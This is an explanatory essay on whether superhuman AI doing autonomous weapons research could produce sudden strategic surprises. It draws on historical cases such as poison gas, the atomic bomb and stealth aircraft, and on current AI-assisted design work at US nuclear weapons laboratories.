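# Autonomous military R&amp;D by superhuman AI and the risk of sudden surprise in weapons

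## What would count as a sudden qualitative surprise in weapons?

Autonomous military R&D is weapons research and development in which AI systems do most of the work, and possibly choose its direction, with little human involvement. The dispute concerns superhuman AI, which outperforms the best human experts at the relevant research tasks. A state that used such AI for weapons research might obtain a new kind of weapon before its rivals, existing treaties or even its own armed forces could adapt.

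Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advanced AI may bring breakthroughs that alter the strategic balance as nuclear weapons did, and that these could catch rivals off guard. Their candidates include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation, and sensors that can find submarines wherever they hide. They also allow for weapons that nobody can yet describe. In their view, superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would also speed up all military innovation. Such a general acceleration could bring forward a long run of familiar improvements without a single breakthrough, while a laboratory could invent one extraordinary weapon even if everything else moved at the usual pace.

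### New in kind, or only better

A qualitative change in weapons makes an existing defence, doctrine or treaty category fail, rather than merely weakening it. A missile with 10% more range brings a few more bases within reach, and the other side has to move some aircraft back, buy more interceptors or accept somewhat more risk. Its planners already know how to do these things. A sensor that makes hidden submarines visible would be a qualitative change, because a submarine that carries nuclear missiles depends for its safety on being hard to find, and a navy cannot restore that safety by buying more of the same submarines.

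The test depends on what stops working on the other side, not on how clever the technology is, so a modest piece of engineering can pass it. The line is not perfectly sharp. A sensor that found one submarine in ten would weaken the defence, and one that found nine in ten would probably break it, but the threshold depends on how many surviving submarines their owner thinks it needs. Treaties can fail in a similar way. A limit on missiles and launchers does not cover a weapon that is neither, so the parties would have nothing to count during verification (checking that the others comply).

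Steady improvement, if fast enough, could amount to a change in kind and make a defence fail without any single breakthrough. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, the next ten years would hold a century of progress at the old rate. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines makes its first deployment, the science would be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and the paper offers no timeline.

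### Surprised compared with whom?

Surprise depends on the observer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked the US policy community, which had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI, but it did not shock most AI researchers. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, uses the episode as its worked example. Chinese researchers' progress had been visible in papers, patents and commercial activity, but officials had too little contact with the people who followed it.

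One definition of a strategic technological surprise is a technology-related development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain, and so requires a major response. The surprised party must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. Warnings may not prevent such a surprise, because the decision maker may have judged the event improbable, heard the warning too early, or ignored it.

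Langan Riekhof and Lin sort these surprises by when they occur in a technology's life. Their categories are emergence, timing, application, diffusion and later effects, plus compounding effects, which arise when several developments reinforce one another. The examples below are theirs.

| Kind of surprise | What catches decision makers unprepared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A breakthrough overturns accepted science | Cold fusion, had it worked |
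| Timing | A technology arrives earlier than expected | The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates |
| Application | People put a known technology to an unforeseen use | Hobby drones that spot for artillery and drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Diffusion | A technology spreads before norms and standards can catch up | Smartphones and large language models |
| Later effects | Consequences appear years afterwards, sometimes in another field | The printing press; asbestos |
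| Compounding effects | Several technologies or social changes reinforce one another | The internet in combination with personal computers and smartphones |

A weapon that AI invented could belong to any of these rows. A known type of sensor that arrived twenty years early would be a surprise of timing, and it might damage a rival's plans as much as a surprise of emergence, the popular image, in which a weapon uses physics that nobody had thought of. Langan Riekhof and Lin think surprise from emergence is less likely today because so much innovation happens in the open, but that reasoning fits civilian science better than secret weapons research. Pruet and colleagues consider it an unresolved question whether AI will make significant discoveries inside a datacentre, where outsiders could observe very little.

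Surprise and qualitative change are separate properties. The Soviet missiles that US intelligence discovered in Cuba in 1962 were not new, but their location was a surprise. A quantum computer able to break today's encryption would make a whole class of defences fail, but specialists widely expect one eventually, so only its timing could surprise them. DeepSeek's R1 counts as a strategic technological surprise under the Hoover definition, although no defence failed when it appeared. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that policymakers have some discretion under this definition over what to call strategic, so an anxious government can turn a middling advance into a strategic surprise by responding to it as one.

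Whether a weapon's arrival is "sudden" also depends on how long it takes compared with the time others need to respond to it. Eight years from first idea to service could be very fast for a navy whose submarines are built to last decades, even though it would feel slow to the engineers.

### From an idea to a weapon in service

An idea goes through several stages before it becomes a usable weapon, and claims about AI-made weapons mean different things depending on the stage. For the submarine sensor, the idea is that a submarine might disturb its surroundings in some measurable way. Design turns the idea into a specified device. Computer simulation estimates whether the device should work. A prototype is the first physical example, and testing exposes it to realistic conditions, after which the designers often have to redo parts of the work. Production makes the device in quantity. Fielding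 puts it into service in useful numbers, with trained users and support.

The idea, design and simulation stages are mostly work on information and could in principle take place inside a datacentre. From the prototype onwards, the work usually needs materials, test ranges, factories and people. An AI system might produce a thousand promising sensor designs, but the designs alone would not make any submarine detectable. Cyberweapons are the main exception, since the prototype is already a program and production is mostly copying it.

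Unlike an ordinary scientific result, a weapon also has to work against an opponent who can respond to it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, remarks that nature is honest, in that it may be hard to understand but does not set out to deceive, whereas opponents in war do. If a sensor finds the inventor's own submarines in trials, the physics works, but an enemy who learns of it may change patrol routes, use decoys or attack the sensor. It may therefore be unclear whether a defence has failed or only weakened until the other side has had a chance to respond.

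### Three degrees of AI autonomy

AI can be responsible for more or less of the work at each stage. The simplest division has three degrees and roughly follows the levels used for civilian research in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey of automated discovery by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025).

In the first degree, the AI assists. An engineer poses a narrow problem, such as how strong a signal a given sensor would pick up, and a model returns a prediction. In the second, the AI carries out tasks that people set. For example, an engineer asks for a sensor that meets a specification, and the system plans the steps, runs the simulations, discards the failures and returns a result. In the third, the AI chooses the research direction. It might conclude that undersea sensing deserves more effort than radar, and move its own work there.

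The meaning of "fully autonomous" depends on the scale used. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, an AI system reaches full agentic discovery when it forms, tests and revises hypotheses with minimal human intervention, even though people still set the broad direction. The technical report on an openly released AI model, *ZGCM-1* (2026), has a stricter top level, which requires the AI to identify research objectives for itself. A system could therefore be fully autonomous on the survey's scale but one level short on the other. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also considers who accepts a result. At the third of its five levels, AI does a substantial part of the research while people keep the authority to verify it. In a weapons programme, that authority would include deciding whether a design has passed its tests.

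AI can also have different degrees of autonomy in different tasks within one programme. *ZGCM-1* reports its core contributors' ratings of how autonomous AI was in their work of building a model. They rated AI as planning and executing operational tasks, such as running experiments, within goals that people defined. They rated it two levels lower in designing model architectures and learning algorithms, where it followed workflows that people had specified. These ratings are a team's judgements of its own AI research project, so they apply only loosely to weapons. But they are a reason to ask which tasks AI does autonomously in any programme described as "autonomous".

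Autonomous military R&D, as defined above, requires at least the second degree across most of the work, but not the third. It also does not require superhuman ability, because autonomy and skill vary separately. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, made what King calls a qualitative advance in prediction, but it solves a problem that people defined and does not choose what to study next. Conversely, an AI system could run an entire weapons laboratory while doing only mediocre science.

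In King's categories, an agentic scientific system plans and executes research on a computer, while a self-driving laboratory also selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have defined. Such a laboratory could take AI beyond simulation into some prototype work and testing, though its experiments would still fall far short of a sea trial.

### The AI that invents and the AI inside the weapon

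The question of surprise concerns how a weapon's design came about and how quickly. This is separate from whether the weapon is autonomous, meaning that it selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one, which is the subject of most public argument about military AI. Human engineers can design a drone that picks its own targets, and an AI system can design a coating that hides an aircraft from radar and contains no software. A weapon can also involve both, if one AI system designs a drone and another flies it. Pruet and colleagues make a similar distinction when they limit their paper to AI capable of broad cognitive work and leave out narrow uses such as late-phase targeting, though they note that general systems are beginning to take over specialised functions.

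### Terms for the largest effects

The research organisation RAND uses the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), gives the example of a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that a first strike would completely disable the victim's means of retaliating in kind. Mitre treats wonder weapons separately from a slower shift in national power, in which the ability to adopt a technology can matter more than being first to invent it.

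A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Bostrom used it to mean the ability to set up a single world authority and dictate the future. Because that is hard to check against any particular weapon, pimpale uses the narrower test of whether an actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A wonder weapon need not give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for weapons that would let a state subdue its adversaries in most respects but leave their nuclear deterrents intact.

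Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It usually depends on missile submarines, because an attacker cannot find them to destroy them. A counterforce strike aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. A sensor that exposed submarines would matter chiefly because it might make such a strike look feasible. It could also matter before anyone had built it, if a rival that feared it started a preventive war to stop its opponent from becoming stronger later.

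## Have weapons changed abruptly before?

Weapons have changed abruptly several times, but not often, and most states that got a new weapon first lost their lead within a few years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, systematically tried to count how often technological progress leaps far ahead of its earlier trend. Several of the trends it examined were military.

### How often progress jumps

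*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) takes a measure such as the height of buildings, extends its past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculates how many years of progress at the old rate separate a new record from the trend. If building heights had been rising by one metre a year, a tower 150 metres taller than the trend predicted would be a jump of 150 years. Only jumps of at least ten years counted.

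Across 37 trends, the researchers found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend, and five that clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from the trend by at least ten years, but Grace did not find them remarkable because the earlier data were too noisy or too sparse. Three of the ten largest events involved new weapons: the Paris Gun of 1918, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957. A fourth, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, used a modified bomber.

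The trends averaged one of these large, clear jumps per thousand years. At that rate, a government that tracked a hundred unrelated measures of military performance would expect about one jump a decade. The rate is probably too high, because the researchers mostly picked trends that somebody already suspected had jumped. Grace also warns that much of the data is somewhat unreliable and that the method involves many judgements, though she would be surprised if better work added or removed more than three events from the list of clear jumps.

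The atomic bomb is by far the most striking military case. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT are needed to match one kilogram of it. This figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. For the bomb dropped on Nagasaki it was about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, which would have taken some 5,500 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates about 7,000 years, and other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000. Progress did not return to its old pace afterwards. By 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*.

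However, the size of the jump depends heavily on the measure. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is spread over the first nine bombs. The first atomic bombs were therefore not clearly cheaper as explosives, although AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, and its conventional prices cover only the explosive material. Neither measure captures the qualitative change that mattered most to defenders. An air defence that shot down nine bombers in ten might have saved a city from a conventional raid, but one surviving bomber with an atomic bomb could destroy it.

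The Paris Gun, by contrast, set a record without making any defence fail. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that the researchers knew of was about one mile. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A jump like this seems fairly typical, since jumps were much more common in secondary features of products than elsewhere. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Counting jumps would therefore exaggerate how often weapons change in kind.

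A jump can also be foreseeable. Grace estimates that the intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Rockets had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with aircraft over that distance because they could not fly far enough. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so one that can cross an ocean must travel far faster than any bomber. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump.

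She also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends that had a relatively sharp change of pace, fourteen had at least one that coincided with a jump. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a first surprising weapon would be a reason to expect further fast progress in the same field.

### Six weapons and how long their lead lasted

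Trend lines do not show who was unprepared for a new weapon or what its first owner gained. The cases below are among the best known of the twentieth century.

| Weapon | From idea to use | Who was surprised | How long the lead lasted | What ended or eroded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Late 1914 to April 1915 | Allied troops at Ypres | Five months | Masks, then British gas attacks |
| Tanks | February 1915 to September 1916 | German troops on the Somme | Eighteen months | Breakdowns, artillery, then German tanks |
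| German nerve agents | Discovered in December 1936; never used in the war | Allied governments, in April 1945 | More than eight years, in secret | Germany's defeat |
| US atomic bomb | December 1938 to August 1945 | Japan and most of the world | Four years | The Soviet test of August 1949 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | All-out effort in 1945 to first test in August 1949 | US intelligence | None, since the US already had the bomb | Not applicable |
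| Stealth aircraft | 1975 to service in 1983 and combat in 1989 | Air defence planners outside the US | More than thirty years | Better radar, then Chinese stealth aircraft |

Gas reached the battlefield fastest. The chemist Fritz Haber urged the German army to release chlorine over enemy trenches, and German industry already made the gas in quantity, so the army could attack within months. On 22 April 1915 the cloud opened a gap of about four miles in the Allied line near Ypres. A German deserter had warned the French, but their commanders did not act. German commanders had treated the attack as an experiment and lacked the reserves to exploit the gap. Allied troops improvised masks within days, and Britain released its own gas at Loos on 25 September. Germany argued that the attack fell outside the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, because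 the army had released the chlorine from cylinders.

The British navy set up a committee on "landships" in February 1915, and the army sent the first tanks into battle on 15 September 1916. It had only 49, and many broke down before they reached the German lines. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 tanks broke through a strong defensive position in a day, but German counterattacks recovered most of the ground within about two weeks. Germany relied chiefly on artillery against tanks and built only about twenty of its own, which it first used in March 1918. Tanks eventually made trench defences inadequate, but this took years, larger numbers and new tactics.

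Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered the first nerve agent in December 1936 while looking for insecticides. The German government made the work secret, and by the end of the war it had thousands of tonnes of nerve agents. Allied gas masks alone gave poor protection against them, and the Allies learned of the agents only when they examined captured munitions in April 1945. Hitler never ordered their use, and historians give several reasons, including fear of retaliation. In 1943, one of his chemical weapons advisers had wrongly told him that the Allies probably knew of the same agents, so Germany did not know it had a lead.

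### The atomic bomb and the Soviet reply

The atomic bomb went from a laboratory discovery to use in war in less than seven years. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think such weapons possible a few years before that. Soviet leaders were less surprised than most because they had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The US monopoly lasted until 1949 but did not allow Washington to dictate terms. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year before it had an atomic bomb.

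The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the CIA's best guess of mid-1953 and less than one year before mid-1950, the earliest date the agency considered even remotely possible. Both dates come from *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent to President Truman in July 1948. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum but put the surprise in timing at five years or more. Some individual Americans had expected the bomb to take much longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had talked of up to twenty years.

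*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the estimate went wrong. In 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their later estimates moved towards the end of that range, becoming more precise but less accurate. They believed, based on geological surveys from before the war, that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. A source in eastern Germany reported that a factory there was making 30 tons a month of a purified material, when total US production was three to five tons a year. In such quantities, the material had no plausible use outside a uranium programme. The analysts trusted the surveys even though they calculated that the factory's shipments implied far more uranium than the surveys allowed.

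They also used the American programme as a timetable. This made too little allowance for the help the Soviet programme got from published information, espionage and captured German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work. Espionage alone saved it a year or two, according to Burr (2009), who edited the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test. Analysts repeated the estimate of 1953 in a paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, when other parts of the US government were already studying its radioactive debris.

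Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only a few months and that he did not think the United States had been taken by surprise. He was measuring from the earliest possible date, and several members were not persuaded. The government responded as though it had been surprised. The test helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 policy paper that called for a massive increase in military spending.

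The Soviet Union was still far from having a usable arsenal when it tested its first bomb. Burr notes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The analysts had badly misjudged when the first bomb would exist, but the date they predicted was close to when the Soviet Union had bombs in useful numbers. By then the United States had lost its monopoly but still had far more weapons.

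### The long lead in stealth

Stealth aircraft kept their lead far longer than the other weapons in the table, although their scientific basis was never secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how edges scatter radio waves, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. Engineers at the American company Lockheed used the theory in 1975 to predict how strongly an aircraft's shape would reflect radar. A demonstrator flew in 1977 and the F-117 attack aircraft entered service in 1983, which was fast by the standards of modern procurement. The US government acknowledged the aircraft in 1988 and first used it in combat in Panama in 1989.

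China's J-20, the first stealth fighter fielded by a rival, entered service only in 2017. The advantage had already shown its limits in 1999, when a Yugoslav air defence unit shot down an F-117 with a missile system from the early 1960s. Still, one loss among many missions did not make stealth useless, and other countries took decades to build anything comparable. Ufimtsev's theory was in print, so the lead must have depended much more on money, computing, materials and manufacturing skill than on knowing the idea.

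Gas, by contrast, gave only a short lead, because once the Allies had seen it, they could copy it and protect their troops with fairly simple equipment. In both cases the length of the lead depended on how hard the weapon was to copy and whether a simple countermeasure existed, and had little to do with how original the idea was.

### Technologies that were not weapons

Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than specific weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude, came out of commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The electric telegraph let governments command distant forces in near real time. Steamships and quinine, the malaria drug, extended the reach of European armies. Pruet and colleagues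 also mention the stirrup, which some historians credit with reshaping medieval warfare and society, although many medievalists reject that account.

These examples are better evidence about the size of the effects than about their speed. John Harrison's sea clock made its trial voyage in 1761, but navies took decades to equip their ships with chronometers. Grace counts the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 among the ten largest jumps, because a short message no longer had to spend more than a week on a ship. But the first cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later.

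CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also contrasts military innovations with broader ones (CSET 2021). Its military example is blitzkrieg, for which the German army reorganised around motor vehicles and radios between the wars. Its broader example is the Industrial Revolution, which made industrial capacity and access to certain resources central to national power. Such effects take longer to appear. The tank is partly an example of both. Britain had it first, but Germany used it most effectively in 1940, after both sides had had more than twenty years to think about it.

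Slow change does not always give the weaker side a chance to adapt, though. Steamships had been in commercial service for more than thirty years when the British steamer *Nemesis* attacked Chinese forts and war junks in 1841. The technology was familiar in Europe, but the Chinese navy had no effective defense against it and faced the results of decades of gradual progress all at once. Pruet and colleagues' argument is therefore compatible with sudden surprise, and it adds to the places a surprise could come from.

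In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Allen and Chan (2017) examine how the US government handled four transformative technologies: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They conclude that radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies. After 1945, American officials seriously discussed both placing atomic weapons under international control and attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. Allen and Chan also conclude that some arms races are unavoidable but can still be managed. As an example of failed restraint, they cite an 1899 agreement not to drop weapons from the air, which did not prevent air war in 1914.

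Allen and Chan also point to civilian trade. Britain sold the Soviet Union its Nene jet engine soon after the Second World War, and a Soviet copy powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought Western aircraft in Korea. A country could thus lose its lead through an ordinary export decision, without any spying or breakthrough by its rival. A leading country also does not always benefit from developing a weapon further. In their account, the United States gave up biological weapons partly because they were becoming cheaper and simpler, so further American work might mainly have helped weaker states catch up.

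### A small and dramatic sample

Six weapons are too few to yield a reliable rate of surprise or a typical length of lead. People also remember them because something dramatic happened. A technically new weapon need not be decisive. Germany's V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and no defence could stop it in flight when Germany began firing it at Paris and London in September 1944, but Germany still surrendered eight months later. Secret projects that failed before outsiders heard of them are even harder to count, and leaving them out makes invention look more productive than it was.

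The AI Impacts data partly correct this, because they include famous inventions that turned out not to be jumps. Breech-loading rifles are one example, since other guns of the time could fire about as fast. But the data measure performance, so they miss surprises such as the Soviet test, which showed that another country had acquired a known weapon.

Human researchers also developed all these weapons, and none of the states involved had scientists who thought ten or a hundred times faster than their rivals' scientists, or produced a long series of unrelated breakthroughs within a year or two. The record therefore gives little direct guidance on what superhuman AI could do at the idea and design stages, but it is more informative about the later stages. AI Impacts cites a breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs in which 90% of the money went on building factories and producing the nuclear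 material, and faster physicists would still have needed both. By contrast, chlorine needed hardly any new factories and reached the battlefield within months of Haber's proposal.

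## How much weapons research do AI systems do today?

In a few published projects at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, AI systems already do much of the design and simulation work, while people set the goals. No public evidence shows an AI system choosing the direction of weapons research or inventing a new kind of weapon. But most of the work is secret, and much of the rest is known only from announcements by the organisations responsible. Results that outsiders have checked are the strongest evidence, followed by tools that staff already use, and then announced plans.

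### Commercial models on classified computers

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads and oversees the Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratories. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. According to OpenAI, researchers at all three laboratories share the machine. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox article in which Gary Grider of Los Alamos recalls that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people came to depend on the model surprisingly fast.

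Frontier AI is therefore in use inside the US weapons complex. But heavy demand does not show what researchers use it for, since a request to tidy up code adds to demand just as much as a request for a new design. The safest interpretation is that the models assist researchers, which is the first of the three degrees of autonomy.

The models also lack some of the knowledge that weapons work needs. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often answer questions relevant to NNSA's work poorly, because the laboratories hold the specialised data. The three laboratories spent a year building a prototype model that learns from all their data without moving any of it. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data. The laboratories then share only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training,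 average them, and repeat the process. The prototype shows that shared training is possible, but not that the model is good at weapons physics.

Access to the best models has also been slow. In November 2025, three months after the o3 announcement, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote from Los Alamos in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many highly consequential defence needs. They blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. NNSA has since authorised its first cloud computing service for secret and restricted data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. In the same article, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said the agency could not keep up with industry if each purchase took five to seven years.

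### AI agents that design fusion experiments

Published research on inertial confinement fusion is the best public evidence of what AI can do with physics close to that of nuclear weapons. In this kind of fusion, a laser or another driver compresses a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until the fuel fuses. The research may one day lead to power stations, but it also has military uses. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says the laboratory's giant laser mostly serves to mimic the conditions in an exploding nuclear weapon.

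Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025), in *URSA*, had AI agents at Los Alamos design a fusion capsule. People chose the general type of capsule and the goal of maximising the predicted output of fusion reactions. One agent searched the literature, debated with two internal critics and proposed a first design. A second agent ran a physics simulation of the design and used the result to try to improve it, and the researchers told it ten times to find something better. The first design produced no fusion, but within ten simulations the agents had a design close to the best available. A standard statistical search method needed 47 to 65 simulations to do as well.

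The researchers suspect that the agents did better because the language model had learned about fusion from published work, while the statistical method started with no such knowledge. That seems plausible, but the comparison rests on a handful of runs. The simulation was also one-dimensional, so it left out the uneven compression that often spoils real capsules. On the other hand, the agents used OpenAI models from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available.

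A Livermore-led team has built a similar system called MADA, described in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025). Its agents can set up simulations, submit them to a supercomputer and use the results to train an emulator, a fast approximation of the full simulation. The emulator runs in about two microseconds, compared with about five minutes for the simulation. In one demonstration, the agents used an emulator based on some 3,000 simulations to try 20 designs at a time. By the ninth round, every design they tried passed the threshold for predicted ignition. Shachar and colleagues say that before applying the system to real experiments, researchers would have to calibrate it against experimental data, estimate its uncertainty and account for the ways the simulation departs from reality.

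*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team later used MADA on a related problem, an instability that can ruin a capsule. They ran 1,800 simulations on one of Livermore's largest computers. A scientist states the objective and the limits in ordinary language. The agents then pick the cases to run, launch the jobs, analyse the intermediate results and change their search strategy, and the scientist can step in to review their proposals. Researchers previously did much of this work by writing scripts and monitoring job queues. This is a clear case of the second degree of autonomy, because the scientist still sets the task.

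The underlying language models still make serious errors in physics. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Los Alamos and the chip company NVIDIA, put 250 expert-written fusion questions to 22 models, three times each and without internet access. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scored 69.2 out of 100. Every model did worst on numerical calculations, with critical errors in 58% to 71% of answers, depending on the model. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 access to the scientific literature did not significantly change its score.

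The test has some weaknesses. Three AI models graded the answers, and two of them (GPT-5.4 and NVIDIA's own Nemotron Ultra) were also being tested. Human experts checked only 30 of the grades, though they agreed with all of them. Stronger models than the top scorers were also available by the time the study appeared. Still, the test is closer to an independent check than anything the AI companies publish about themselves, because Los Alamos has no obvious interest in making commercial models look bad.

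Models that make so many mistakes can produce good capsule designs, probably because the physics simulation does the calculations and exposes the bad proposals. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful if checking each answer takes five minutes of computer time. Grosskopf and colleagues doubt that a language model could reach a good design by reasoning alone. If AI agents do depend on simulations in this way, they should do best where a trustworthy one already exists and less well where the physics is poorly understood, which is also where a fundamentally new kind of weapon might come from.

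### The Genesis Mission and its first flight test

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, experiments and data with AI systems. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) quotes the mission's goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. From the start, the department listed the reliability of the nuclear stockpile and faster development of materials for defence among the mission's aims.

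Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven of the US Department of Energy's 26 challenges as concerning nuclear weapons and national security. Most of this work is still only planned. Some of it is defensive, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material. In other projects, which are closer to weapons research, AI would search decades of records from old weapons tests, schedule experiments on mock weapon materials and adjust them as they run, and improve the handoff between warhead designers and producers.

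The laboratories are now starting on the projects. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that those two laboratories will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and Tri-Valley CAREs says that Livermore will lead ten more. A minerals project is not weapons research just because a weapons laboratory works on it, though much of the science has both civilian and military uses. NNSA has the more ambitious aim of developing "self-improving AI models" for advanced physics and engineering, according to its request to industry for ideas, but the request is not evidence that such models exist.

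The most advanced public result is a test vehicle called Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone that carries no warhead and measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. NNSA dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah in May 2026 and called both flights successful (NNSA, 2026).

Williams describes how people and AI divided the work in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks. Engineers gave a commercial frontier model the specifications for the test vehicle and its payload, and the model generated thousands of initial options. Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design over several rounds. People made the final selection and checked it against the original requirements. The Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA production site,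 made the body on an industrial 3D printer.

Williams calls the machine the "principal designer". Under the definitions used here, it counts as AI of the second degree, because people decided what to build, set the requirements and accepted the result. The case is still notable because the work went beyond simulation to a physical object that flew.

The time and money saved by the AI are harder to estimate. NNSA says that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but published no baseline for either figure. Williams puts the saving at perhaps tenfold per flight test, compared with conventional test vehicles that cost $1–2 million each. The two cost figures may measure different things. More importantly, the project also used supercomputing and 3D printing, and printing the body in one go would have saved a lot of time even if people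 had designed every part. An industry team also needed most of a year to get its model running securely on Venado, work that later projects may not have to repeat.

A test vehicle is also easier to develop than a warhead. Its engineers could check the design with well-understood aerodynamics and then drop the vehicle from an aircraft, but the United States no longer conducts nuclear explosive tests. Williams still wants to extend the method to weapons. He writes that Genesis will be used to improve warhead designs and that he hopes to devise weapons beyond those currently planned, quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions.

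### No known breakthrough

Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not led to a breakthrough with the potential to undermine US military superiority. This is the most direct public statement on the question from people inside a weapons laboratory. They had reason to mention such a breakthrough, because they were arguing that current defence plans would not keep the country safe and that the laboratories needed a dedicated AI computing centre. But secrecy rules would have kept a classified American discovery out of a public paper.

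They warn against taking comfort from the lack of news, because a country that made such a discovery would try to hide it and, in their view, the United States was not doing enough of this research itself to know what others might find. No official appears to have publicly contradicted them since then, and Williams's essay of September 2026 presents Aires Tide as a faster and cheaper way to develop systems, not as a new kind of military capability. AI models have improved a great deal in the year since the statement, so it is weaker evidence about the end of 2026 than about the time it was made.

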